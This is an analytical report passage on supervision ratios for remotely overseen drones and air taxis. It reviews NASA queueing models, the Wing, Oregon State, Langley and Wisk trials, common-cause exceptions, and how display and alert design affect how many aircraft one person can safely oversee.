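In 2025 the NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler applied the same model to an air-taxi supervisor's radio calls in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*. They took their timings from an earlier simulation in which twelve licensed pilots each supervised four or twelve air taxis flying between imagined vertiports in San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight needed seven calls to air traffic control: one to request departure, two to request passage through controlled airspace, three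 to report leaving a control zone and one to request arrival. In most calls, the pilot made a request, the controller replied and the pilot read the reply back.

Saephan and Sadler used 1,075 recorded exchanges. The average length they fed into the model was 14.7 seconds with four aircraft and 13.8 seconds with twelve, and they estimated the values in between. They then simulated a half-hour of traffic 1,000 times for each fleet size, adding a call to the queue whenever an aircraft passed a reporting point. From the resulting call rates they calculated these averages:

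| Aircraft | Share of time busy with calls | Average wait before a call starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 5.8 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

The pattern matches the worked example. The busy share rises steadily, but the wait increases almost tenfold as the fleet triples. In one simulated run with twelve aircraft, the supervisor was on the radio for eleven and a half minutes without a break. With twelve aircraft, the pilots in the original simulation rated their workload near the top of the scale, which fits the model's result.

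Earlier research that Saephan and Sadler cite found that people supervising several vehicles perform worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. In the model, the workload for six to ten aircraft falls between these limits, but this doesn't support a ratio of 1:10 because the model counts only radio calls. At ten aircraft, the radio alone takes up 68% of the supervisor's time, so checking batteries, watching the weather and handling any other exception would push the total past 70%. Saephan and Sadler also doubt whether the limits apply to this kind of work, and suggest that the best range may differ between applications.

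A limit on the supervisor's busy time does not protect the aircraft in the queue either. In the worked example, a supervisor who is busy 40% to 70% of the time oversees 12 to 21 aircraft. With 21, the average wait is more than four and a half minutes, which would be too long for many exceptions. With three, the supervisor is busy far less than 40% of the time, but exceptions get the quickest attention. Having too little to do is a concern because boredom reduces situation awareness, but a company can give the supervisor other work that they can drop at once, which seems safer than adding aircraft to keep them busy.

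The NASA model makes two simplifications, one that lengthens its estimated waits and one that shortens them. The formula assumes that call lengths vary widely, but most of the recorded calls were within a few seconds of the average. Correcting for that with a standard formula would cut the average wait at twelve aircraft from 56 seconds to about 32. The model also assumes that the supervisor moves from one call to the next instantly, which Saephan and Sadler call unrealistic. If each change of aircraft took only three seconds, a supervisor of twelve would be busy 98% of the time and the average wait under the original formula would be about eleven minutes. The results for four to eight aircraft are much less sensitive to these assumptions, so they are more useful.

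Since radio calls can fill most of a supervisor's time, one way to raise the ratio is to get rid of them. Lacher (2025), in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, compiled ideas for doing so from experts convened by NASA. The experts also worried that a supervisor who hears several controllers on different frequencies might answer for the wrong aircraft, and that slow replies might force controllers to leave bigger gaps between flights. Their main idea was for aircraft to use automated equipment to keep clear of traffic, much as pilots flying by eye do without a controller separating them. Another was to give an aircraft a dedicated pilot for the parts of a flight that need one. Automated separation would make calls rarer, and a dedicated pilot would take the most demanding aircraft out of the supervisor's queue. The experts thought both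 ideas needed more research, and NASA has adopted neither as its official position.

### Exceptions with a common cause

The most dangerous assumption in all these calculations is that exceptions are independent. The assumption is reasonable for faults like an overheating motor, which doesn't make problems on other aircraft more likely. But a thunderstorm, a failed mobile network or a sudden airspace closure can affect every aircraft in the area in the same minute.

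The calculation is much simpler when every aircraft needs individual attention at the same moment, but the result is much worse. If each needs two minutes, the last one waits two minutes for each aircraft ahead of it.

| Aircraft affected at once | Average wait | Wait for the last aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 20 | 19 minutes | 38 minutes |

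With 20 aircraft per supervisor, the supervisor would reach the last one after a half-hour air-taxi flight should have ended. If an exception becomes dangerous after five minutes, one supervisor can again handle at most three aircraft alone.

This risk barely shows in the supervisor's average busy time. If such an event happened once in every hundred hours of operation, it would add only one exception to every hundred that each aircraft already raises. A company that looked only at the average would therefore see no reason to lower its ratio. It should calculate the ratio twice, once for ordinary exceptions and once for the worst event that could affect the whole fleet, and use the lower result.

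Real waits in a shared event could be longer, because each aircraft may need more than two minutes. When airspace closes, each diverted aircraft needs a landing pad, and the pads available to the fifth aircraft depend on where the supervisor sent the first four. When a network fails, the supervisor may be unable to send any commands but, under Boeing's procedure, must still contact air traffic control about each aircraft.

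The best protection is a single command that deals with the shared problem for the whole fleet. Wing's pause button does this for take-offs, but not for drones already in the air. If each aircraft can find a safe place to land without competing with the others for it, one order to land can replace twenty separate decisions. Companies also need procedures for dividing the aircraft among colleagues, and enough staff to do so.

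The NASA-sponsored m:N Working Group (2025) listed the shared causes that it thinks companies should consider, including the command link, hacking, software and hardware, the operations centre, GPS, detect and avoid, weather and drone traffic management systems. It also proposed that anyone checking the safety of a multi-aircraft operation should analyse such causes specifically. The list includes no estimate of how often each cause occurs, which a company would need to know to choose a ratio with confidence.

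### Why NASA's working group stopped looking for one ratio

The working group brings together people from government, industry and universities to remove obstacles to flying several aircraft at once. Its original name came from the ratio of m people to N aircraft. It first set out to find the ideal or smallest number of people who could safely oversee a given number of aircraft, according to *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)* (2026) by Aptima, the research company that runs the group's meetings.

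By March 2024 the group had reorganised its teams, mostly around what makes supervision difficult instead of around types of aircraft. Scheff and Sadler (2024), in *m:N Working Group*, recorded that the teams for large aircraft and for high-altitude platforms had disbanded. New teams covered evaluation methods, interventions and exceptions, and access to airspace, while a team for small drones continued independently.

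Samantha Emerson, who leads Aptima's work for NASA on safe human-to-UAV ratios, said that no systematic method existed for setting the ratio, which she called "a function of other factors and how they interact" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios*, 2025). The factors include the complexity of the aircraft and its mission, the supervisor's tasks and how often the supervisor has to intervene. Aptima later added the density of other traffic and the size of the area under supervision.

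At its July 2025 meeting, the group's team on exceptions reported that it had begun writing the ratio as m:E:N, with E standing for exceptions. It had sorted exceptions by seven characteristics and was planning simulations, drawing on NASA's queueing work, of how they accumulate for a supervisor. Participants in another discussion asked whether "system complexity" would be a better term than "ratio", because the same numbers can describe very different operations. Julie Adams, who led the study of Wing's supervisors, told the meeting that communication demands affected workload more than the number of aircraft did, though Aptima limits that finding to the operations she discussed. By February 2026 the group had renamed itself the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations (RAM-AO) Working Group, dropping the ratio from its title. Its exceptions team now wants companies to be able to run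 a scenario thousands of times and find safety problems before applying to the FAA.

The worked example supports the change. The supervisor's busy time depends on the number of aircraft multiplied by how often each needs help and how long the help takes, so the number of aircraft alone is a poor measure of workload. If each aircraft needed help once every ten hours instead of every hour, a supervisor of twenty would be busy only 7% of the time. Exceptions would wait about nine seconds on average, less than they do with three aircraft that need help hourly. Making aircraft more reliable can therefore improve safety more than assigning fewer aircraft to each supervisor.

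The number of aircraft still matters when they all need help at once. If twenty aircraft need separate decisions in the same storm, the last one waits 38 minutes, no matter how rarely each one fails by itself.

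## Testing the number of aircraft with real supervisors

The queueing estimate assumes that a supervisor notices every exception and deals with it in a known time, which only a trial with people can test. In a typical trial, researchers put supervisors at a simulator, vary the number of aircraft, stage a few exceptions and compare the results. The published results seem to conflict badly. One team concluded that supervising 76 drones was no harder than supervising about 30, while supervisors in a NASA project worried about going from four aircraft to ten.

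### What to measure

Response time runs from when an exception appears until the supervisor acts on it, so it includes the time taken to notice the exception. Researchers also have to count missed events, the exceptions that a supervisor never acts on or acts on too late. If they average only the successful responses, a supervisor who overlooks the hardest cases will look faster than one who responds to them slowly.

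Researchers cannot observe workload directly, so they measure it with questionnaires, body sensors or both. On NASA's Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. On the Bedford scale, they rate how much spare capacity they had. Questionnaires interrupt the job and depend on people judging themselves well. Sensors record heart rate or pupil size continuously, but researchers have to decide how much workload a given reading represents.

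To measure situation awareness, researchers can freeze the simulation without warning and ask supervisors, for example, where each aircraft is, how high it is flying and which sector it will enter next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. In *NASA Study*, NASA researchers Chancey and Politowicz (2024) planned a trial using this method.

A supervisor can have a low workload and poor awareness at the same time. A bored supervisor who has overlooked a storm will report a low workload, so a low workload score alone does not show that a supervision ratio is safe.

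### Six Wing supervisors and 76 drones

Adams and colleagues tested seven of Wing's pilots in command at a company training centre. They discarded one pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six were men aged 28 to 45 who had held their current jobs at Wing for one month to four and a half years.

Each pilot worked two simulated 60-minute shifts on the same day, at least an hour and a half apart. The pilots used Wing's real interface to follow drones in Wing's delivery simulator, over an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas-Fort Worth that was larger than their usual area. In the first shift, three pilots had an average of 27 drones in the air from 10 nests, and the other three had an average of 31 from 24 nests. In the second shift, all six had an average of 76 drones in the air from 24 nests. The second-shift average was about 90 drones in the first week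 of testing and about 62 in the second, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

Every shift had six ten-minute parts in the same order: a quiet period, an encounter with one crewed aircraft, another quiet period, an encounter with two crewed aircraft, a third quiet period, and bad weather. The crewed aircraft needed watching but did not come close enough to justify pausing deliveries. About 52 minutes into the shift, an experimenter changed the weather report to show high winds (in the first shift) or low cloud (in the second). The correct response was to pause the system.

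Wing's pilots can only pause the system or order a drone to land. They very rarely order a landing, and the researchers left that command out of the trial.

The pilots wore a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a headset microphone and a band on each forearm. An algorithm turned measurements such as heart rate, breathing, pupil size, speech and muscle activity into a workload score. Scores below 20 counted as underload, 20 to 59 as normal, and 60 or more as overload. In each ten-minute part, the pilots also rated their own workload twice and answered three questions about the situation.

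### A model that predicted overload

The researchers compared the measurements with predictions from IMPRINT Pro, a program that models how much work a set of tasks involves. Its standard method adds the same workload for every extra drone, so monitoring 76 drones would be 76 times as much work as monitoring one. That is implausible for someone scanning a map, and Adams and colleagues replaced it with this formula:

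w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of monitoring n drones, a is the workload of monitoring one, ln is the natural logarithm, and r is the rate that controls how quickly workload grows. The formula assumes that workload rises in proportion to the time needed to search a display, and that search time grows more slowly than the number of items on the display. Adams and colleagues first wrote it as w = a + b ln n, then replaced b/a with r. Since r does not depend on the units of workload, researchers can estimate it from other data, such as search times.

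They set r at 0.5. With one drone, ln n is zero and the workload is a. With 29 drones, roughly the average in the first shift, it is 2.7a, and with 76 it is 3.2a. Each doubling of the fleet adds about 0.35a, whether the fleet grows from one drone to two or from 38 to 76.

Adams and colleagues based the value of r on two of Adams's earlier projects, not on Wing's pilots. One was military-funded research on robot swarms, from which Adams concluded that one person can supervise more than 100 ground and aerial robots, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. The other was A26, a project by ASSURE, the FAA's university research centre for uncrewed aircraft.

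A26 was meant to help the FAA write rules for one pilot with several aircraft, according to ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components*. A briefing by the FAA (2021) set out the plan: analyse the human limits on monitoring several aircraft, predict the effects by computer, and check the predictions in a simulation with people. Oregon State, Drexel and Kansas State universities did the work, and Adams, Uriarte and colleagues (2022) reported on it in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*. A26 is a weak basis for r because the Wing study cites it among earlier work that it describes as mostly too simplified and too reliant on subjective results.

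With r at 0.5, the model predicted an average workload of 77.8 for the first shift and 91.8 for the second, both far above the overload threshold of 60. The model predicted the highest workload, 118.7, for the encounter with two crewed aircraft while 76 drones were flying, because it treated the two aircraft as separate jobs.

### What the pilots' results showed

The measured workload was about a third of the predictions:

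| Part of the shift | Predicted, 27–31 drones | Predicted, 76 drones | Measured, 27 drones | Measured, 31 drones | Measured, 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quiet period | 65.4 | 82.0 | 31.7 | 34.2 | 30.7 |
| One crewed aircraft | 82.2 | 101.7 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 30.4 |
| Second quiet period | 66.9 | 82.6 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| Two crewed aircraft | 101.6 | 118.7 | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.2 |
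| Third quiet period | 67.8 | 79.8 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 27.7 |
| Bad weather | 85.0 | 98.5 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 30.5 |
| Whole shift | 77.8 | 91.8 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |

Average workload was almost the same in all three conditions, with no statistically significant differences. It stayed in the normal range apart from brief dips into underload, and never approached overload. One crewed aircraft raised workload slightly above the level in the quiet periods, and the increase was similar however many drones were flying. With two crewed aircraft, more drones raised workload, mostly in the later minutes. This effect was statistically significant but very small.

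The pilots' own ratings were lower still. Converted to a scale with a maximum of 100, they averaged 24.0 with 27 drones, 20.8 with 31 and 18.4 with 76. The lowest possible rating on this scale is 14.3, so the pilots reported having very little to do.

Adams and colleagues blame the gap between prediction and measurement on the modelling program and the lack of good models for this kind of work. The pilots' ratings support that explanation, but a model wrong by a factor of three cannot help a company choose a ratio. The trial also did not establish that r is 0.5 or that the curve is logarithmic. Testing the curve would require several fleet sizes, including very small ones.

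The eye-tracking results help explain why more drones did not mean more work. The pilots spent over half of their recorded viewing time on the map of crewed traffic. In the first shift, each pilot looked at Wing's delivery interface for an average of about eleven and a half minutes, or 24 seconds for each drone in the air at a time. In the second shift, this fell to nine and a half minutes, or about eight seconds per drone. The pilots did not try to follow each drone. This is sensible if the drones operate safely on their own, but it makes the pilots less likely to spot a drone that is in trouble and has not raised an alert.

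### Awareness and the missed weather report

The pilots answered most of the awareness questions correctly:

| Question | 27 drones | 31 drones | 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which crewed aircraft is the most erratic? | 94.4% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Do you expect to change the system's status in the next three minutes? | 88.9% | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| Do you expect the system's operability to change in the next two minutes? | 94.4% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
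| All questions | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Adams and colleagues call this good to very good awareness, but most of the questions were easy. When no staged encounter was on the map, the researchers accepted any crewed aircraft as the "most erratic" one. Outside the weather period, the right answer to the other two questions was always "no". A pilot who named any crewed aircraft and said "no" every time would have answered at least 14 of the 18 questions in a shift (78%) correctly without understanding the situation.

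The questions in the weather period were a better test, because pilots could answer them correctly only if they had noticed the new report and paused the system. In the first shift, four of the six pilots answered wrongly more than two minutes after the report changed, and three of them were still wrong nearly six minutes after the change. Altogether, seven of the twelve answers that depended on pausing were wrong. The researchers attribute these errors to pilots not noticing the weather or not reacting to it.

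The pilots did better in the second shift, with 76 drones. Adams and colleagues attribute this to learning, which is plausible because the pilots had met the same kind of event earlier that day. The researchers could not alter the live conditions shown in Wing's usual weather tools, so they presented the weather report as text on a slide, which may also have contributed to the slow responses. A working service could add an alarm.

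Even so, the missed report matters more for safety than the average workload. The pilots were not overloaded when they missed it, and their fleet was not unusually large, since the errors were most common with about 30 drones.

More drones can also make a delay more harmful without making the job feel any harder. Suppose each delivery flight lasts ten minutes. If a supervisor pauses the system six minutes late, about 19 more drones take off into the high winds when 31 are in the air, and about 46 more when 76 are in the air. The trial's results do not give the average time from the weather change to the pause, which would be one of the most useful figures for this event.

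### Whether the trial "debunks" the older view

Adams and colleagues go too far when they write that their results "debunk" the traditional theory that having more aircraft harms a pilot's performance. But they have good evidence against the simplest form of that theory, in which each extra drone adds a fixed amount of work. If that were true, going from about 30 drones to 76 would have had an obvious effect, even with only six people.

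The main reason is that the trial kept the number of exceptions fixed as the number of drones rose. Each shift had three crewed aircraft and one change in the weather, whether 27 drones were flying or 76. None of the drones broke down, lost its command link or needed an order to land. In the queueing estimate, extra aircraft create more work because each one brings its own exceptions. With that effect removed, extra aircraft added almost no work in the trial.

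This was partly deliberate. The researchers chose conditions they expected to make little difference, to get a baseline for a second phase. They therefore cannot conclude from the lack of a difference that the number of drones does not matter in general.

Practice could also have hidden an increase in workload caused by the larger fleet, because all six pilots had that fleet second, after an hour with the smaller one. During the first shift, measured workload fell by 6 points for one group and almost 10 for the other between the first quiet period and the third. Many pilots said the beginning felt harder because they did not know what to expect. In the third quiet period, when the pilots had settled in, workload was two to three points higher with 76 drones than with 27 or 31. That difference is small and could be chance, but it is in the direction the older theory predicts.

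Six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, although the researchers calculated that this number gave them an 89% chance of detecting one type of medium-sized effect. For comparison, Chancey and Politowicz calculated that they needed 25 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference in awareness. Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't show that there is none. To show that any difference is too small to matter for safety, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out one of that size.

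The smallest fleet was also already large, at 29 drones. By the researchers' formula, going from one drone to 29 multiplies the monitoring workload by 2.7, while going from 29 to 76 raises it by only 18%. The trial therefore tested only fleet sizes across which the formula predicts little change in workload, and it could not show whether supervising 29 drones is harder than supervising one.

Finally, the participants worked for Wing, which benefits if each supervisor can oversee more aircraft, and they used its software in its own building. Experienced staff are the right people to test first because they do the job. But Wing had already selected and trained them, so the results may not apply to new recruits or supervisors at other companies.

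Oregon State and Wing planned a second phase that would vary the size of the area, the density of drones and the geography. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published any results. In a short follow-up paper, *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025), Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess modelled one pilot supervising a large delivery fleet over a city. They found that the number of aircraft had a small effect on workload and that other visual and mental demands better explained changes in workload. This conclusion is more careful than "debunk", but it is not independent confirmation, because Bhagat Smith and Burgess also worked on the Wing trial.

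### Four aircraft over a wildfire

Oregon State University found signs of strain with far fewer aircraft when the supervisor had more to do. Its *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes a simulation, also led by Adams, in which certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft dropping water or retardant on a wildfire. The aircraft followed planned routes by themselves, but the pilot had to select each one to command it, answer radio instructions from the person coordinating the aircraft, listen to the pilots of crewed aircraft and redirect aircraft to avoid collisions.

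The university reports that the pilots supervised the four aircraft successfully, even in complex situations. Their performance fell when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at once from distant places. The article includes no figure for this decline. According to the article, a pilot who is steering one aircraft away from traffic cannot take in a radio instruction that arrives for another.

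In the Wing trial, dealing with two crewed aircraft at once hardly changed the pilots' workload. They only had to watch the aircraft and decide whether to pause, whereas the wildfire pilots had to work out a new path for a particular aircraft while people were talking to them. This fits Adams's view that communication demands matter more than the number of aircraft.

NASA's early research produced detailed requirements for the displays and alerts that help a remote pilot keep clear of other aircraft, but it assumed that each pilot had only one aircraft. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) presented results from a later simulation in which pilots controlled several. It noted that performance has often been worse with more aircraft, and that the number a pilot can manage depends largely on the automation and the pilot's other tasks. A display that works well for one aircraft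 may therefore need testing again before a supervisor uses it for several.

### NASA Langley and the step from four to ten

NASA's Langley Research Center has studied the question with its own ground-control software, MPATH. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) reports two early studies. In one, six people supervised simulated drones, and in the other, seven supervised real ones, each with only one aircraft at a time. Even so, according to the feedback, someone did not notice until after the flight that the command link had failed.

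In 2022 the team had one person supervise two aircraft, one real and one simulated. The researchers did the supervising themselves, so this was not a formal study. Pop-up alerts got in their way when they switched between aircraft, and they knew too little about the aircraft they had not selected. They also wanted the software to make them confirm the selected aircraft before it accepted a command. A trial with only one aircraft per supervisor cannot reveal the risk of sending a command to the wrong aircraft.

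The worry about ten aircraft comes from Langley's later work with the Florida Institute of Technology. According to Aerospace America, the researchers flew five drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one. They then used simulations to ask supervisors about monitoring several. When the supervisors saw still mock-ups of a screen with ten aircraft, they were concerned about the amount of information and thought that monitoring ten would greatly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that "scaling from 4 to 10 vehicles would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display.

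A consultant who attended the presentation told Aerospace America that the researchers had firmly indicated that more than four aircraft would be problematic. She called this the first indication of what the ratio should be in practice. The evidence does not support a limit of four. People looked at pictures of a screen and said what they expected, but did not supervise ten moving aircraft. Their main complaint was about a display that designers could change. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said that the results might not apply to every kind of operation and that the number depends on what the supervisor has to do.

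The feedback is still useful. Supervisors consistently said they could not monitor several aircraft at once and would need to leave routine work to the automation so they could deal with problems. Wing's pilots worked in much the same way, giving each drone only a few seconds of attention.

Chancey and Politowicz's planned trial would provide better evidence on small numbers of aircraft. Participants would watch recordings of two or four simulated air taxis, numbers chosen to approximate Wisk's plan for three. A memory task would periodically take them away from the screen for a short or long time. The simulation would then freeze, and they would answer questions about the aircraft. The researchers wanted to know whether longer and more frequent interruptions make people lose track of the aircraft, and whether four are harder to follow than two.

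By October 2024, eight of the planned 30 people had taken part, and the researchers' slides from that month contain no results. The design is good for measuring awareness because it has control runs without interruptions and questions with checkable answers. But the participants cannot give the aircraft any commands, so the trial will not show how quickly or how well they would act.

Chancey and Politowicz also reviewed earlier research on how many aircraft one person can supervise, and summarized the answer as "it depends". The limits they listed ranged from two aircraft to eight, and one study had people managing twelve missiles. They cited the delivery company Zipline as an example of one person with 24 drones.

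### Wisk's test with three aircraft

In July 2026 Wisk and NASA announced a simulation in which one Wisk supervisor oversaw three air taxis. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* reports that engineers linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View to an air traffic control simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated aircraft flew established instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, south of San Francisco. Air traffic controllers used their existing tools and talked directly to the supervisors, in both routine flights and contingencies.

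This tested supervisors on radio work with real controllers. Wing's supervisors do hardly any radio work. The teams recorded the right measurements for judging how many aircraft one person can supervise: response times to calls, delays in completing tasks, situation awareness, and workload on both the Task Load Index and the Bedford scale.

The news reports differ on what the simulation achieved. Ryan wrote that it evaluated whether one supervisor could oversee three aircraft, while Aerospace Testing International wrote that it showed one supervisor can. The latter also reported that Wisk called the result a critical milestone. Erick Corona, Wisk's head of system and operations integration, called the simulation the first test of the 1:3 ratio with NASA in a realistic, high-workload setting. He said that proving one person can safely manage several flights is essential to making air taxis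 affordable.

Neither AIN nor Aerospace Testing International reports any results from the measurements. They do not say how many supervisors took part, how long the sessions lasted, which contingencies the teams staged or whether anyone missed a call. Nor do they mention a comparison with one or two aircraft. The public therefore knows that Wisk and NASA ran the test and that Wisk was pleased with it, but cannot judge how easily the supervisors coped. The ratio is plausible, since three aircraft is within the range of earlier research and below the number in the wildfire simulation. A regulator would need the response times and the list of contingencies to rely on this test as evidence.

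### Why 76 drones and four aircraft can both be fair findings

The trials asked people to do very different jobs:

| Trial | Aircraft per supervisor | What the supervisor did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon State and Wing | 27 or 31, then 76 | Watched one area and could pause take-offs | Measured workload and awareness of six people |
| Oregon State wildfire simulation | 4 | Commanded each aircraft, answered the radio and avoided traffic | Reported success, with worse performance during traffic encounters |
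| NASA Langley | 4 and 10 | Commented on simulations and still mock-ups | Opinions |
| Wisk and NASA | 3 | Managed three flights and talked to controllers | Company's conclusion, without published figures |

In the Wing trial, a storm required one decision for the whole fleet, while over the wildfire each aircraft needed its own commands and radio replies. Overseeing 76 drones would be impossible if Wing's supervisors had to answer a controller about each one. With Wisk's aircraft, a supervisor could probably oversee many more than three if the aircraft needed no radio calls, clearances or choice of landing site.

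The automation differs too. Wing's drones need no commands for a routine delivery, whereas the wildfire pilots had to order each take-off and reroute aircraft to avoid collisions. A ratio of aircraft to supervisors measured with one kind of automation may be far too high for another.

What counts as success in a trial also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A delivery company might accept a supervisor who occasionally takes five minutes to notice a change in the weather, if its drones can cope with the wind or land safely by themselves. The same delay could be unacceptable when an air taxi carrying four passengers needs to divert and its battery is running down. Two trials with the same response times could therefore justify different numbers of aircraft per supervisor.

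For these reasons, neither number can serve as a general limit. The Wing trial does not justify ten air taxis per supervisor at Wisk, nor do Langley's mock-ups justify restricting Wing to four drones. Each company needs a trial with its own tasks, automation and failures.

### What a convincing trial would add

The most useful addition would be failures that affect individual aircraft and become more frequent as the fleet grows. In a delivery trial, these might include a lost command link, a navigation fault or a drone that has come down near a road. In an air-taxi trial, two aircraft could need new landing sites while a controller is calling about the third. Both trials should also include at least one event that affects the whole fleet and requires a separate decision for each aircraft, because the queueing estimate gives the longest waits in that case.

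Dangerous failures are rare, which makes them hard to test. If six supervisors each face one staged failure and all respond in time, the true rate of missed failures could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 supervisors it could be almost 10%, and it takes about 300 tests without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. Repeating the test with the same few people is a poor substitute for testing more people, because they soon learn to expect the failure, as Wing's pilots seem to have done with the weather.

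A company with a running service could collect more data by adding simulated exceptions to ordinary shifts. Airport security services already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The company would have to make sure a simulated problem never distracted a supervisor from a real one, perhaps by having a colleague ready to take over the live flights.

Trials also need long periods in which nothing happens. Wing's pilots were tested for only an hour at a time and had something to deal with in half of the ten-minute parts. They also had to respond to 30 questions and ratings in that hour. This kept them alert, and being asked whether they expected to change the system's status may have reminded them to check the weather. A supervisor several hours into an uneventful shift gets no such reminders. Chancey and Politowicz note that boredom and complacency can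 reduce awareness just as overload can, so supervisors may find it harder to handle the first exception after three quiet hours than three exceptions in a busy hour.

The participants should have a range of experience and include people who do not work for the company. An independent team should choose the failures and keep their timing secret. Half of the participants should start with the larger fleet so that practice does not favour either size. The trial should also include a much smaller number of aircraft, ideally one, because comparing 30 drones with 76 cannot test Boeing's condition that such supervision be at least as safe as piloted flight.

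Before the trial starts, the company should state the slowest response it will accept for each kind of exception and how many misses would make it lower the ratio. Otherwise it can describe almost any result as a success. No agreed standard for these limits exists yet, but Aptima reported in 2026 that a team in the NASA-sponsored working group is developing an evaluation framework with measures of workload, system performance and safety.

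## Organising the control room

Much of a supervisor's job depends on how the company arranges the control room. The company chooses the display, the alerts and the commands, and decides how colleagues divide the aircraft and how long a watch lasts. Each choice can change how many aircraft one person can safely oversee, even if the aircraft stay the same.

### What the screen shows

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military supervisors to monitor the condition of simulated drones, and improved the display in stages. At first the supervisors could open only one drone's data at a time and compared 13 readings with a paper checklist. They needed five minutes to check one drone and three minutes to notice that a drone had left its route.

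The researchers then labelled each reading as normal, warning or fault, and showed all the drones' data together. The time needed for the check fell to two minutes, and supervisors noticed most faults within about five seconds. The researchers later gave each drone a single status icon on the map and added an alert for leaving the route. Supervisors then noticed a route deviation in five seconds and could oversee 15 to 17 drones. On the original display, five drones had exhausted them within an hour. The same five people took part in every stage, so practice may explain some of the gain. They also had no tasks other than monitoring.

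People use different parts of the screen when they supervise larger fleets. A laboratory at NASA's Ames Research Center built an interface for supervising 100 small delivery drones. It has a map in the middle, lists of drones, tasks and alerts on the left, and battery and altitude data, text chat and checklists on the right. Scheff (2021), in *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)*, interviewed aviation specialists who had used it in simulation with 12 drones and then with 100. With 12, they followed each drone on the map. With 100, they paid little attention to drones flying normally, reacted to the ones in trouble and relied more on the side panels. They felt able to manage without passing any drone to a colleague. However, only two of the 100 drones developed a fault, and the specialists' sense of coping is weaker evidence than recorded response times.

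*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how supervision gets worse as the fleet grows. Six experienced drone pilots wore a headset that displayed a three-dimensional miniature of a city centre, with a flat map and a status board beside it. They supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, for seven minutes each, in varying order. GPS failures rose in proportion to the number of drones, so this was a harder test than the Wing trial, where the number of exceptions stayed fixed. The researchers paused each session three times to ask the pilots questions.

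| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the inspection's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload on the Bedford scale (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

When the pilots went from five drones to ten, their awareness of the drones' condition fell by about a quarter, but their awareness of the inspection fell only a little, which is worse for safety than the reverse. These figures are imprecise because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely. The lower output per drone with 15 drones may have little to do with supervision, because the drones covered about 480 of the 532 available points and had few left to inspect.

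Two pilots suggested grouping the drones by building so they could monitor and command each group as a unit. A delivery company could similarly show all the drones heading to the same district as one line on the screen, which expands when one of them has a problem.

### What triggers an alert

A tool that improves the response to each fault can reduce the number of aircraft one person can handle. In a study by Porat and colleagues, supervisors spotted most faults in about five seconds once the display labelled them, but needed 13 minutes on average to find the cause. When the researchers added graphs of how each reading had changed over time, supervisors found the cause within five minutes in 95% of cases. However, they could then oversee at most ten drones, because they spent more of their time investigating.

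A company that records only how fast supervisors acknowledge alerts will miss most of the time they take to regain an understanding of the situation. This delay shows up as a late or mistaken command after a prompt acknowledgement. To shorten it, the alert should show what changed and when, how the aircraft is already responding, and how long the supervisor has to decide.

Too many alerts cause a different failure, in which people clear them without reading them. *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, by Petty and Ghatas, describes this happening in a simulation at NASA's Langley Research Center. Five people at a time, in two control rooms, each flew one simulated drone in shared airspace. Warnings from the traffic-management service got in the way of the aircraft controls, so participants dismissed them quickly, with little time to take them in. They also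 found the display cluttered with flight paths and wanted it to mark any drone that had left its approved airspace.

The participants rated mental demand at about 4 out of 10 in all five scenarios, including one with an emergency landing and an early return in the same airspace. Petty and Ghatas call their results exploratory because participants went through the scenarios in the same order each day and researchers sometimes replaced absent participants. The complaints about warnings are still worth acting on because they came from people with only one drone each.

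If a storm sets off a wind alert, a battery alert and a delay alert on each of ten drones, their supervisor receives thirty alerts about one problem. Software should combine them into a single fleet alert that lists the affected drones. Such alarm floods are easy to detect in the system's logs, because supervisors acknowledge alerts faster than anyone could read them.

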